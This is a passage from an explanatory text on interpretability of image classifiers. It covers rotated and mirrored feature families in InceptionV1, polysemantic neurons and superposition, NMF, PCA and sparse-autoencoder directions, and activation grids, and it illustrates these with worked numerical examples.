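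A network can also build a rotated family from features that have no angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes channels that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smoother area on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object. Their input features respond to fine or coarse patterns regardless of direction, so T(a) = a. Rotating the patch of weights that detects fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other turns one member of the family into the next.

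### Combining curves into a circle

A circle looks the same at every angle, so for a circle detector b, T(b) = b. The rule becomes W(a → b) = W(T(a) → b), and the patch of weights still rotates as before. Every curve detector therefore connects to the circle detector through the same patch of weights, rotated to match the curve's angle.

With four curve detectors, the circuit could work like this:

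1. The circle detector has a weight of 1 for the top arc of a circle, but only at the position above its centre.
2. It has the same weight for a right-hand arc to the right of the centre, a bottom arc below it and a left-hand arc to the left.
3. It adds up these four activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

If each arc that is present has an activation of 1, a complete circle gives 4 − 1 = 3, and a top arc and a right-hand arc in the correct places give 2 − 1 = 1. After a clockwise quarter turn, the top arc becomes a right-hand arc on the right and the right-hand arc becomes a bottom arc below the centre, so the result is still 1. Four arcs in the wrong places give 0. The detector therefore loses information about rotation but keeps information about the arrangement that makes a circle.

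InceptionV1 uses this arrangement at more than one size. Small curve detectors feed a small-circle detector in mixed3a, and the larger curve detectors of mixed3b feed a large-circle detector in mixed4a.

### Combining left- and right-facing dog heads

For dog heads, the transformation is mirroring. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced a circuit across four layers of InceptionV1 that detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately before combining them:

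1. Over three layers, one set of channels detects parts of dogs facing left, and a mirrored set detects the same parts facing right.
2. At each step, channels for one direction excite their successors for that direction and inhibit those for the other. A channel for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck.
3. At the end, both pathways excite channels that respond to a dog's head in either pose.

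In a simplified version of the middle step, the weights are 1 within a pathway and −1 between pathways. If the left-facing detector has an activation of 5 and the right-facing one has 2, the next layer has activations of 3 and 0, and the final detector adds them to get 3. Mirroring the photograph swaps the pathways' activations but leaves the final 3 unchanged. If both detectors have an activation of 5 at the same place, they cancel and the final detector gets 0, so the circuit responds to either pose alone but not to both at once.

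The real final step also depends on position. The positive weights for the two poses extend from the centre in different directions, which brings both snouts to about the same point. The image optimized for such a detector can combine both poses into a dog with impossible anatomy, because the detector responds to either one.

A network could detect dog heads more simply by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. InceptionV1 has some connections that bypass the two pathways, and *Zoom In* leaves it to later work to test whether editing the weights changes the detector as expected. The circuit is therefore a well-supported description of part of the computation.

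### A network with sixteen forced rotations

To test their account of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues built rotational symmetry into a network loosely based on it and trained the network on ImageNet. Half of the network's channels came in families of sixteen rotated copies, and the other half had to give the same response at every rotation. The design guaranteed the copies but did not specify which features they would detect.

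In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the researchers found families much like those of InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, fur parting in a particular direction, and "divots" (sharp curves that stick out). They regard this as a successful prediction, since nothing in the design specified these features. But they identified the families by looking at pictures, so the comparison depends on their judgement.

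The network's accuracy on test images was "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to making no effort to tune it, so this isn't good evidence that forced rotations make a classifier worse. It's also unclear whether a well-tuned network of this kind would learn the same families.

### Measuring learned equivariance

*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) uses a score instead of visual inspection. For a quarter turn, the method rotates the image, runs the network on it and takes one channel's grid of activations. It compares this grid with the rotated grids of every channel for the original image, and keeps the best match. In a perfect family of four curve detectors, the "right" channel's grid for the turned image would match the rotated grid of the "up" channel for the original.

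They measure the match with Pearson correlation, which, unlike the more common cosine similarity, ignores the average level of the activations. For example, two grids with the values (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but a Pearson correlation of −1, because one rises where the other falls.

The method doesn't require anyone to choose a family, but it works only for transformations that map the grid exactly onto itself, such as quarter turns. It therefore can't check the finer angles between the ten curve detectors. Taking the best match among many channels may also raise the score a little by chance.

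Bruintjes and colleagues applied it to six trained ImageNet classifiers, four of them convolutional. For shifts, a channel's best match was no better than its match with itself, so the networks hadn't learned separate channels for different positions. For rotations, early layers had many matches between different channels, as expected from the InceptionV1 studies.

Among the six networks, those with more translation equivariance in their early and middle layers tended to be somewhat more accurate on ImageNet. Just before the class scores, the correlation between translation equivariance and accuracy was almost perfect. Rotation equivariance before the final pooling had little relation to accuracy. With only six networks, which also differ in many other ways, these correlations do not show that equivariance made any of them more accurate. The convolutional networks also had more equivariance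 in their early and middle layers than the two transformer-style networks. In the Lie derivative comparison, which used the final scores, the convolutional networks had no such advantage.

Other experiments used small images and changed one factor at a time. Training on randomly cropped images increased translation equivariance from the middle layers onward. Networks with more channels per layer were less equivariant, although they were equally invariant at the end. The researchers suggest that small networks benefit more from a compact representation. To study rotation, they trained some networks on upright handwritten digits and others on digits rotated by random quarter turns. The early and middle layers were about equally rotation-equivariant in both cases, so at least some rotated copies form even when the task doesn't require them.

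### Are the neat families hand-picked?

Researchers who search thousands of channels for neat families will probably find some, and the published examples are often the cleanest. Olah and colleagues worry that they may be fooling themselves. Methods that include every filter or feature in a layer are a better test.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, looked for mirrored copies of filters. They trained versions of VGG11, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and matched each of the 64 first-layer filters with the filter closest to its mirror image. In a network trained to give the same scores for an image and its mirror image, every filter was either nearly symmetric or had a mirrored twin. In a network trained on randomly mirrored images without this requirement, the twins were less exact but still clear.

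They also explain why twins should form. If a second training run starts with mirrored copies of the first run's filters and sees every image mirrored, it ends with a mirrored copy of the first network. The two runs are equally likely if mirrored images are as common as the originals. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on the same data are usually almost the same once their channels are put in a suitable order. If so, reordering a network's channels should turn it into its mirror image, which is possible only if it already contains the mirrored filters.

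The conjecture has experimental support but no proof. The argument also works only if transformed images are as common as the originals, which is reasonable to assume for mirrored photographs but not for upside-down ones. It therefore explains mirrored dog heads better than rotated curves.

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) looked for rotated and mirrored families in mixed3b automatically. A group crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one point of an image and learns to predict the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of the image, made from 16 rotations with and without mirroring. Each feature it learns therefore shows how the activations change as the image is rotated or mirrored.

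Gorton compared every pair of features at the rotation or reflection where they were most alike, then grouped similar ones. The groups largely matched the families that earlier researchers had found by hand. This match makes it less likely that the families are an accident of which features those researchers selected, although a person still had to look at the groups and name them. The comparisons also showed that curve features repeat only after a rotation of 360 degrees, while a line feature repeats after 180.

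### Sparse autoencoders that respect symmetries

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for the same object in each orientation. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) train one to give the same features for every rotated version of an image. A separate matrix M, the same for all images, predicts how a quarter turn changes the activations. Applying M twice predicts the effect of a half turn. If a network had four perfect rotated copies of a detector, M could simply move each activation to the next copy.

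On artificial images of simple shapes, the learned matrices explained more than 97 percent of the variance in the transformed activations of three quite different networks. This is good evidence that rotation affects those activations almost linearly, at least for simple shapes. It is not evidence that the networks have separate rotated channels, because M can also mix channels in any proportions.

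Erdogan and Lucic then trained small classifiers on the features to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain shape was present in a certain orientation. The classifiers were more accurate with features from their autoencoders than with features from the alternatives, including group crosscoders, but their autoencoders reconstructed the original activations less well. Classifiers that used the network's activations directly were often more accurate still, so the comparison is useful mainly for choosing between autoencoders.

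### Missing copies

Learned families can have gaps, which a design with forced copies would not allow. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. The copies may also be inexact, since one channel can have slightly different connections or respond to something the others do not. So it can be a mistake to study one member and assume the rest work the same way.

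A network does not always need every copy of a feature. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a feature that appears in several orientations in every image. Detecting it in one orientation is then enough to classify the image correctly, and a small network may benefit more from using the other channels for something else.

Some of the missing curve detectors exist without having their own channels. "Double curve" channels, which respond to curves at two very different angles, cover part of the gap. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve features, each a combination of channels, at several of the missing angles. One double curve channel split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double one. With a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the double feature weakened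 and the two single ones grew stronger.

Gorton calls this a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. Still, the examples show that a network can detect a feature even when no single channel is devoted to it. Someone who looks only at pictures of individual channels could miss those curve detectors.

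## Is a single neuron the right thing to visualize, or a group?

The "double curve" channels respond to two versions of the same shape, but some channels higher up in InceptionV1 respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 55 in mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A picture of this channel that shows only a cat would be accurate but misleading, because nothing in it would suggest cars.

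### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron, here meaning a whole channel, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports many such neurons in InceptionV1, as well as many that match a single idea.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has channels, so features have to share them. For example, three kinds of object could share two channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) point out in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that under this hypothesis, interpreting a single neuron may be no more principled than interpreting an arbitrary direction.

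| Object at one position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 3 |
| Fence | 0 | 4 |

Channel 1 responds to cats and cars, and channel 2 to cars and fences. The next layer can still tell all three apart. After a ReLU, channel 1 minus channel 2 is positive only for the cat, channel 2 minus channel 1 only for the fence, and the sum of both minus 4 only for the car. This fails if a cat and a fence appear at the same position. If their activations add up to (4, 4), the next layer detects a car and misses the cat. Sharing channels therefore causes few errors only when the features rarely occur together.

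In this example, the strongest single object for channel 1 is the cat, so an optimized picture may never show a car.

A channel can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. Unit 9 in mixed5a, for example, responds to several kinds of ball, which are all facets of one idea. But it can be hard to tell whether a neuron represents one idea or several. In their work on multifaceted visualization, Nguyen and colleagues describe a neuron near the end of an AlexNet-style network whose visualization looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its 15 most activating images also include whales and sharks. The neuron may detect "something underwater", or it may be a true mixture that helps with many classes. They checked with two methods that trace an activation back to the image, and neither settled the question.

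### Forcing several pictures to differ

One way to find other facets is to optimize several pictures at once and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* measures the difference with Gram matrices, which come from work on transferring artistic styles between images. For one picture, the Gram matrix of a layer has an entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G[i, j] = Σ over x and y of a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j]

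The entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The program writes each matrix as one long vector, vec(G), and adds this diversity term to the objective:

C = − Σₚ Σ_{q≠p} vec(Gₚ) · vec(G_q) / (‖vec(Gₚ)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖)

The letters p and q index the pictures. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, so C rises as the pictures become less alike.

The sum over positions matters because a channel applies the same detector at every position. If a picture gives two channels the activations (2, 1) at one position and zero elsewhere, its Gram matrix has the entries 4, 2, 2 and 1. Moving the feature to another position leaves the matrix unchanged, so the original and shifted pictures have a similarity of 1, and moving an eye from left to right doesn't improve the diversity term. A picture with the activations (0, 3) has the entries 0, 0, 0 and 9.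 Its similarity to the first picture is only 9 / (5 × 9) = 0.2, which does improve the diversity term.

The reward can also add features that the target channel does not respond to. If adding an eye barely lowers the channel's activation but makes one picture's Gram matrix less like the others', the total objective rises. *Feature Visualization* notes that unrelated artifacts such as eyes can appear for this reason. The pictures may also differ in unnatural ways. For the ball channel, a person might want one picture of footballs and another of tennis balls, but the term does not specifically reward that division.

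Requiring every picture to reach a minimum activation would limit the problem. The search for invariances in VGG-19 used a similar constraint, keeping the average activation within 10 percent of the maximum. The pictures could still contain harmless additions, which a researcher would have to find by covering parts of each picture.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

Multifaceted feature visualization gets variety from the starting images instead of from the objective. For a neuron inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues used these steps:

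1. Find the 1,000 images, or patches of images, that activate the neuron most among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set.
2. Record the activations of the neuron's layer for each one. In a convolutional layer, this is the activation vector at one position.
3. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers, then place the images on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
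4. Divide the map into clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
6. Run gradient ascent from each average.

For a class output, the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class were grouped into ten clusters. The resulting pictures for "grocery store" include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. An ordinary optimization run would produce only one of these scenes or a mix of fragments from them. For some pictures, the network's top label was not the class they were optimized for. Two grocery-store pictures had "custard apple" and "fig" as their top labels and "grocery store" second, which is reasonable for pictures of fruit on a shelf.

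Facets became more varied higher up the network. The first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and type of objects. Nguyen and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the trend but do not measure it.

The starting image does not always determine the result. Runs that began with a stuffed pepper and a cut-open pepper both produced something like a whole pepper. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that most starting points lead to them. In another case, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. So a facet's absence from the visualizations is weak evidence that the neuron does not respond to it. The researcher also has to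 choose the number of clusters, since too few will merge separate facets and too many will split a single facet.

### Groups as directions

If one channel can serve several features, a feature may also need several channels. A direction describes such a group by giving each channel z a weight v[z]. To visualize it across the whole image, the program maximizes

Σ_z v[z] · mean of a[x, y, z] over all x and y

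A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all others are 0. Each channel is an axis of activation space, and a direction can point anywhere between the axes. In the table of cats, cars and fences, the car lies along (1, 1), halfway between the two axes.

*Feature Visualization* optimizes an image for the sum of two channels, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics, and gets a black-and-white mosaic. This blend can score higher than separate areas for each feature if both channels can respond strongly at the same place. Suppose each channel can reach 5 alone and 4 when the other is also active. The blend then scores 8 at every position, while black-and-white areas next to coloured mosaics score 5. If the channels interfered so much that each reached only 2 in a blend, the total would be 4 and separate areas would score higher.

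The picture of a direction does not always show one feature. A cat and a fence at the same position also gave (4, 4), which points exactly along the car direction, so an optimizer could reach that direction by drawing the two objects on top of each other. Photographs that strongly activate the direction help identify which feature the network normally represents there.

### Are channels better than random directions?

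If channels are no more meaningful than other directions, there is little reason to visualize channels in particular. *Feature Visualization* summarizes two conflicting findings on this. Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that random directions seem just as meaningful as single channels, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found channels to be interpretable more often. The article reports experience between the two, in which random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than channels did. The random directions it shows were chosen by hand for their clarity, so the pictures don't show how often random directions are interpretable.

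The later finding comes from Network Dissection, which tested it directly. The study randomly rotated the axes of the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then counted how many different visual concepts, such as objects and textures, matched at least one axis.

Suppose two channels have activations (4, 0) for a cat and (0, 4) for a car. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the cat becomes about (2.8, −2.8) and the car (2.8, 2.8). The first new axis responds equally to both, so it looks polysemantic. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network could rotate the activations back and produce the same labels.

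The count fell as the rotation grew. If interpretability belonged to the layer as a whole, the count should have stayed about the same. A complete rotation reduced it significantly in both an AlexNet trained on places and one trained on ImageNet. This is better evidence than impressions of a few pictures, though the count includes only concepts in the labelled dataset.

ReLU may be part of the reason, because it acts on each channel separately and so treats the channel axes differently from other directions. But the test compares channels only with random directions. A carefully chosen direction could be better than either, and several methods try to find one.

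### Dividing one image's activations into groups

Non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, looks for groups of channels that are active together. It begins by flattening a layer's block into a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. For one photograph, mixed4d gives a matrix A of 196 rows and 528 columns. The program then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product is as close to A as possible:

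A ≈ S · G

Each row of G is a group, with one weight per channel. Each column of S gives how strongly one group is present at each position. "Close" usually means a small sum of squared differences.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and a layer has three channels and four positions from left to right.

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
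|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The middle three columns are A and the last two are S. The groups are (2, 1, 0), floppy ears with some fur, and (0, 1, 2), whiskers with some fur. At position 3, one unit of each group gives (2, 2, 2), which matches the table. The fur channel belongs to both groups, which would be impossible if the channels were sorted into separate sets. Based on the amounts in S, the first group is on the left and the second is on the right.

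Unlike this example, a real photograph fits only approximately. Six groups for mixed4d take 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488, so the summary loses some information. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that excluding negative numbers makes the summary less efficient but the groups more independent and meaningful. If negative numbers were allowed, one group could cancel part of another, and the groups might not make sense on their own.

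Lucid, the code library that accompanied the article, includes an example with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The program finds six groups in mixed4d, visualizes each one by using its channel weights as a direction, and uses a coloured overlay to show where it is active. It also estimates each group's effect on a class score by multiplying the group's activations by the gradient of that score. The two leftmost groups each add about 3.7 to the "Labrador retriever" score and slightly reduce the "tiger cat" score. Another group, further right, lowers the Labrador score by 0.5 and raises the tiger cat score by 1.2.

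These groups apply only to the photograph that produced them, because the program chose them to fit its 196 rows. Suppose the next photograph shows a bear, and one position has the activations (0, 4, 0), all fur. The nearest combination of the dog-and-cat groups is two thirds of each, which gives about (1.3, 1.3, 1.3), or equal parts floppy ear, fur and whiskers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore computes new groups for every image. Factorizing many images together gives reusable groups, but each has to fit more varied data.

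### Principal components against neurons

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to choose directions, using activations from many images. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared components with neurons in AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80 percent of the variance in activations, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

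PCA picks its components to capture as much variance as possible, so the variance result was guaranteed, and only the size of the gap is informative. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, because PCA does not use the labels.

To test interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two rows of images for each component or neuron, one ordered along its direction and the other shuffled, and asked them to pick the row with a smooth progression. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer. However, someone could pass this test by following the change from one end of the row to the other, without being able to say what the direction means.

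Suppose half of a layer's activation vectors are (4, 0), for cats, and half are (0, 4), for cars. The first principal component runs from one to the other and accounts for all the variance. A row of pictures along it would show a progression from cat to car, but it combines two ideas that the original channels represent separately.

*Feature Visualization* would count such a mixture as a reason to doubt that a neuron is the right thing to visualize. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same complaint about components, saying that PCA does not train them to be meaningful and calling their lack of interpretability a "major bottleneck".

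Dey, Taylor and colleagues had earlier tested several methods in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They used an artificial set of striped edge filters that varied in frequency, orientation and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed orientation, perhaps because its components must be at right angles to each other. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require this, recovered all three. NMF recovered none, despite its success at dividing up single photographs. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis also recovered every pattern of variation the researchers had expected, while PCA missed some. The researchers judged the matches by eye and warned that knowing what to look for could bias them.

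The evidence supports components as a compact summary of a layer. It is weaker on whether each component is a natural unit.

### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

PCA cannot produce more directions than the layer has channels, so it cannot give cars, cats and fences a direction each when they share two channels. A sparse autoencoder can have more features than channels. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of feature activations f, and its decoder D rebuilds the vector as Df. In a common version, training reduces

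‖a − Df‖² + λ Σ |f|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total feature activation, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features for each input.

The car in the earlier table, with activations (3, 3), shows how the penalty works. If every feature direction has length 1, the autoencoder can rebuild the car exactly from 3 units of the cat feature and 3 of the fence feature, for a total of 6. It can also rebuild the car exactly from about 4.24 units of a single car feature along (0.71, 0.71), which has a lower penalty.

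The curve features Gorton found in InceptionV1 in 2024, including the two from a "double curve" channel, are directions from autoencoders of this kind.

*SALVE* (2025) tests whether such features affect the network's decisions. Its main experiment uses ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, adjusted to recognize ten classes, including golf balls, churches and petrol pumps. The autoencoder takes as input the 512 averages that the network computes just before its class scores. When an image was optimized for one feature, circles appeared first, followed by the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

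The decoder gives every feature a contribution c[j] to each of the 512 numbers. To suppress a feature, SALVE multiplies each weight from number j to the class scores by

max(0, 1 − α · |c[j]|)

where α sets the strength. With a contribution of 0.5 and α = 1, a weight of 2 becomes 1. At α = 2 it becomes 0. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and left the other classes nearly unchanged. On an image that contained both a church and a golf ball, the label changed from "church" to "golf ball".

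A less class-specific feature responded to towers, in photographs of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it hurt accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which the network could presumably still recognize from other features. It also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, an effect no one would expect from a picture of a tower.

These interventions show that the features matter to the output, but the test is fairly easy. Because there are only ten classes and the activations are taken just before the scores, a "church" feature may be close to the "church" score. On a dataset with 100 classes, more features served several classes and the edits had more side effects. Different training runs could also produce different features, though suppressing them had consistent effects. The experiment gives little evidence about the middle layers, where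 the channels are easiest to picture.

### A human test of learned directions

Colin and colleagues' comparison, with 481 participants, is the largest human study described here. The March 2026 version of their paper covers two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They chose NMF over a sparse autoencoder because an autoencoder can learn negative directions, which cannot occur after a ReLU, and is more sensitive to training settings.

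For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to find ten directions in the activations of its layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

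| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar subjects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with similar subjects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers designed the second and third experiments to correct a flaw in the first. If one set of photographs shows monkeys and the other does not, people can answer without noticing what the neuron detects. The researchers therefore looked for contrasting photographs with the same or related labels, but they say this only partly solved the problem.

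People did better in deeper layers with learned directions, but there was no significant trend with neurons. They also did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with learned directions, but there was no significant difference with neurons. ResNet50's directions were spread over more channels than VGG16's, which fits the idea that ResNet50 has more superposition.

The directions had a consistent advantage of 4 to 9 percentage points over neurons and mattered at least as much to the networks' decisions. But people were right more than three quarters of the time with ordinary neurons. The test used photographs, so it does not show whether optimized pictures of these directions would be equally clear.

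### The neurons behind one prediction

A group can also be the neurons that contributed most to one prediction. TEXTER, the 2025 method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, takes the top six and optimizes one picture for the sum of their activations. It then uses CLIP to match the picture with short descriptions, such as "whisker spots" for a cat.

The program chooses the neurons with integrated gradients. It raises all the activations from zero to their actual values in 100 equal steps, and at each step it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every neuron. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its average gradient. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 4 and the class score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation at every step, its contribution is 2.

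The study tested its MACO-generated pictures by feeding them back into the same network and recording how often the network predicted the original class. The test used 1,000 photographs and compared ordinary neurons with sparse autoencoder features.

| Network | Six neurons | Six autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
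| DINO ViT-S/8, a vision transformer | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder was essential for the transformers but worsened the results for the convolutional networks. DINO ResNet-50 fell from 79 to 48 percent, a substantial loss, although the study describes it as small.

The test is partly circular, because the method selects neurons that raise a class score and then checks whether their picture receives that class. It also doesn't measure whether the picture makes sense to a person. Even so, the two kinds of network differed greatly. Neurons were a workable unit for this task in a convolutional network but not in the transformers.

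### The case for keeping neurons

Some reasons to visualize single neurons are practical. A channel is the same from one photograph to the next, and anyone with the trained network can look it up. Learned directions also depend on choices such as the number of groups, the penalty and the training data, so an unclear picture may reflect a poor choice of direction rather than anything about the network.

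The trained weights also connect individual channels, so researchers could read the dog-head circuit by following the weights from one channel to the next. They could do the same for directions by combining the weights of many channels, but each connection would then depend on how well they had chosen the directions at both ends.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds that a feature can be useful to think about even if it is an imperfect detector, and that its mistakes can be interesting. For example, we can still learn something about the network from a dog detector that sometimes responds to a mop. This argument works less well for unit 55 of mixed4e, because responding to cars appears to be part of what the channel does rather than an occasional error.

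For a convolutional classifier, it is sensible to start with single channels and use varied pictures and photographs to identify which ones need splitting. InceptionV1's neurons are unusually meaningful, so this approach may look easier than it is. For a vision transformer, TEXTER's results support starting with learned features.

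## How are many pictures combined so that a person can read them?

Whether a researcher chooses channels or learned directions, there are too many to study one at a time. Mixed4d alone has 528 channels, and a single photograph gives it 196 activation vectors. Several methods combine the pictures so that a person can compare them, and they do this by letting the pictures share one of three things:

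- **Image parameters.** The program computes several pictures partly from the same numbers, so an eye tends to appear in the same place in each.
- **Activation space.** The pictures show different activation vectors from the same layer, which a researcher can compare channel by channel.
- **A map.** The program gives each picture a position on a flat page and tries to put similar ones close together.

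Pictures that are neighbours on a map may share no parameters, and two pictures of nearly the same activation vector can look quite different if the program optimized them separately.

### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

A semantic dictionary replaces channel numbers with pictures. The reader picks a position in a photograph, and the dictionary lists the channels in order of their activation there, each with its optimized picture. The reader sees a floppy ear, a dog snout and some fur instead of 528 numbers. The program makes each channel's picture once and can reuse it for every position in every photograph.

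*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which introduced the idea, argues for pictures over words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings. Some things also have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

The dictionary works only if a channel means the same thing in every photograph. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, so if its picture shows a cat, the dictionary will show a cat even when the photograph contains a car. The article suggests giving such a channel several varied pictures, or building the dictionary from other directions.

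Features that share channels cause a similar problem. In the earlier example with two channels, a cat gave the activations (4, 0), a fence (0, 4) and a car (3, 3). If the channels' pictures show a cat and a fence, the dictionary entry for a car shows a cat and a fence in equal amounts.

An activation grid avoids this by making one picture for the whole activation vector at each position. The program optimizes a picture for the vector's direction and places it at the corresponding position in the photograph. For (3, 3), it could draw a car, although it might also draw a cat on top of a fence. For mixed4d, this produces a 14 by 14 grid of small pictures that roughly follows the photograph's layout.

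A basic grid does not show how strongly the network responded. The vectors (6, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0) point in the same direction, so they produce the same picture even though the first is three times as long. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore scales the area of each picture by the length of its vector, so the picture for (2, 1, 0) has a third of the area of the other.

The grid also blends all the detectors at a position, so a reader can see that something like a dog's head is there, but not which channels contributed. Averaging a channel over all positions instead shows that a floppy-ear detector was active, but not where. Keeping every neuron separate would preserve both the channel and the position, but would require 103,488 entries for mixed4d.

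### Shared parameters

A grid of separately optimized pictures is hard to read because separate runs can produce different images for neighbouring positions, even if the network responded in almost the same way at both. *Activation Grids*, a tutorial with code for the method, gives the example of dog snouts, some of which may face left and others right.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reduces these accidental differences by computing every picture partly from shared numbers:

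Pᵢ = σ(Uᵢ + S)

Uᵢ is picture i's own set of parameters, and S is a set that all the pictures share. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a colour value between 0 and 1. If the shared parameter for a pixel is 1.5 and two pictures' own parameters for it are 0.5 and −0.5, the pixel's value is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 in the first picture and σ(1) ≈ 0.73 in the second. The shared set usually has a lower resolution, so it can influence roughly where an eye goes but not the eye's fine detail.

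The article illustrates the effect with two numbers, x and y, in place of two pictures. The program tries to minimize the loss L(z) = (z² − 1)² for each number. The loss is 0 at both 1 and −1, which could stand for a snout facing right and one facing left. The pair therefore has four equally good solutions. The snouts face the same way in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite ways in (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

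Suppose the program starts at x = 0.3 and y = −0.1. For each number z, the gradient of the loss is 4z(z² − 1), which is −1.092 for x and 0.396 for y. Gradient descent moves each number against its gradient, so with a step size of 0.05, x rises to 0.355 and y falls to −0.120. Neither number affects the other, so they continue in these directions and end at (1, −1).

Now let x = u + s and y = v + s, with s shared. At the starting values u = 0.3, v = −0.1 and s = 0, x and y are the same as before, and so are the gradients for u and v. The gradient for s is the sum of those two gradients, −0.696.

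| | Change in its own parameter | Change in s | Total change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +0.0546 | +0.0348 | +0.0894 | 0.389 |
| y | −0.0198 | +0.0348 | +0.0150 | −0.085 |

Both numbers now rise because x has the larger gradient and pulls y up through s. On the third step, y passes zero. After that, its own gradient also pushes it up, and the descent ends at (1, 1).

The objective is still L(x) + L(y), and all four solutions still have a loss of 0. The shared parameter only changes which starting points lead to which solution. Sharing enlarges the set of starting points that lead to each of the two aligned solutions, called the solution's basin of attraction. It does not force alignment, however, and from (0.3, −0.3) the two gradients cancel in s and the descent still ends at (1, −1).

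### Six group images for 196 pictures

Sharing one set of parameters among all the pictures in a grid would make little sense, since a dog's snout and a cat's whiskers should not look alike. *Activation Grids* instead shares parameters within groups, which it finds with non-negative matrix factorization. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the code works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through InceptionV1 and take the 196 activation vectors of mixed4d.
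2. Factorize them into six groups, which gives the amount of each group at each position.
3. Divide the amounts for each group by the largest one, so that the group's strongest position has a membership of 1.
4. Create parameters for 196 individual pictures and six group images, all in the Fourier basis.
5. Compute each picture from 0.7 times its own parameters plus 0.5 times the sum of the group images, each multiplied by the picture's membership in that group.
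6. At every step, choose 64 pictures at random and change the parameters so that each responds more strongly in the direction of its own activation vector.

The random choice saves memory. Over the 1,024 steps in the example, each picture comes up about 334 times.

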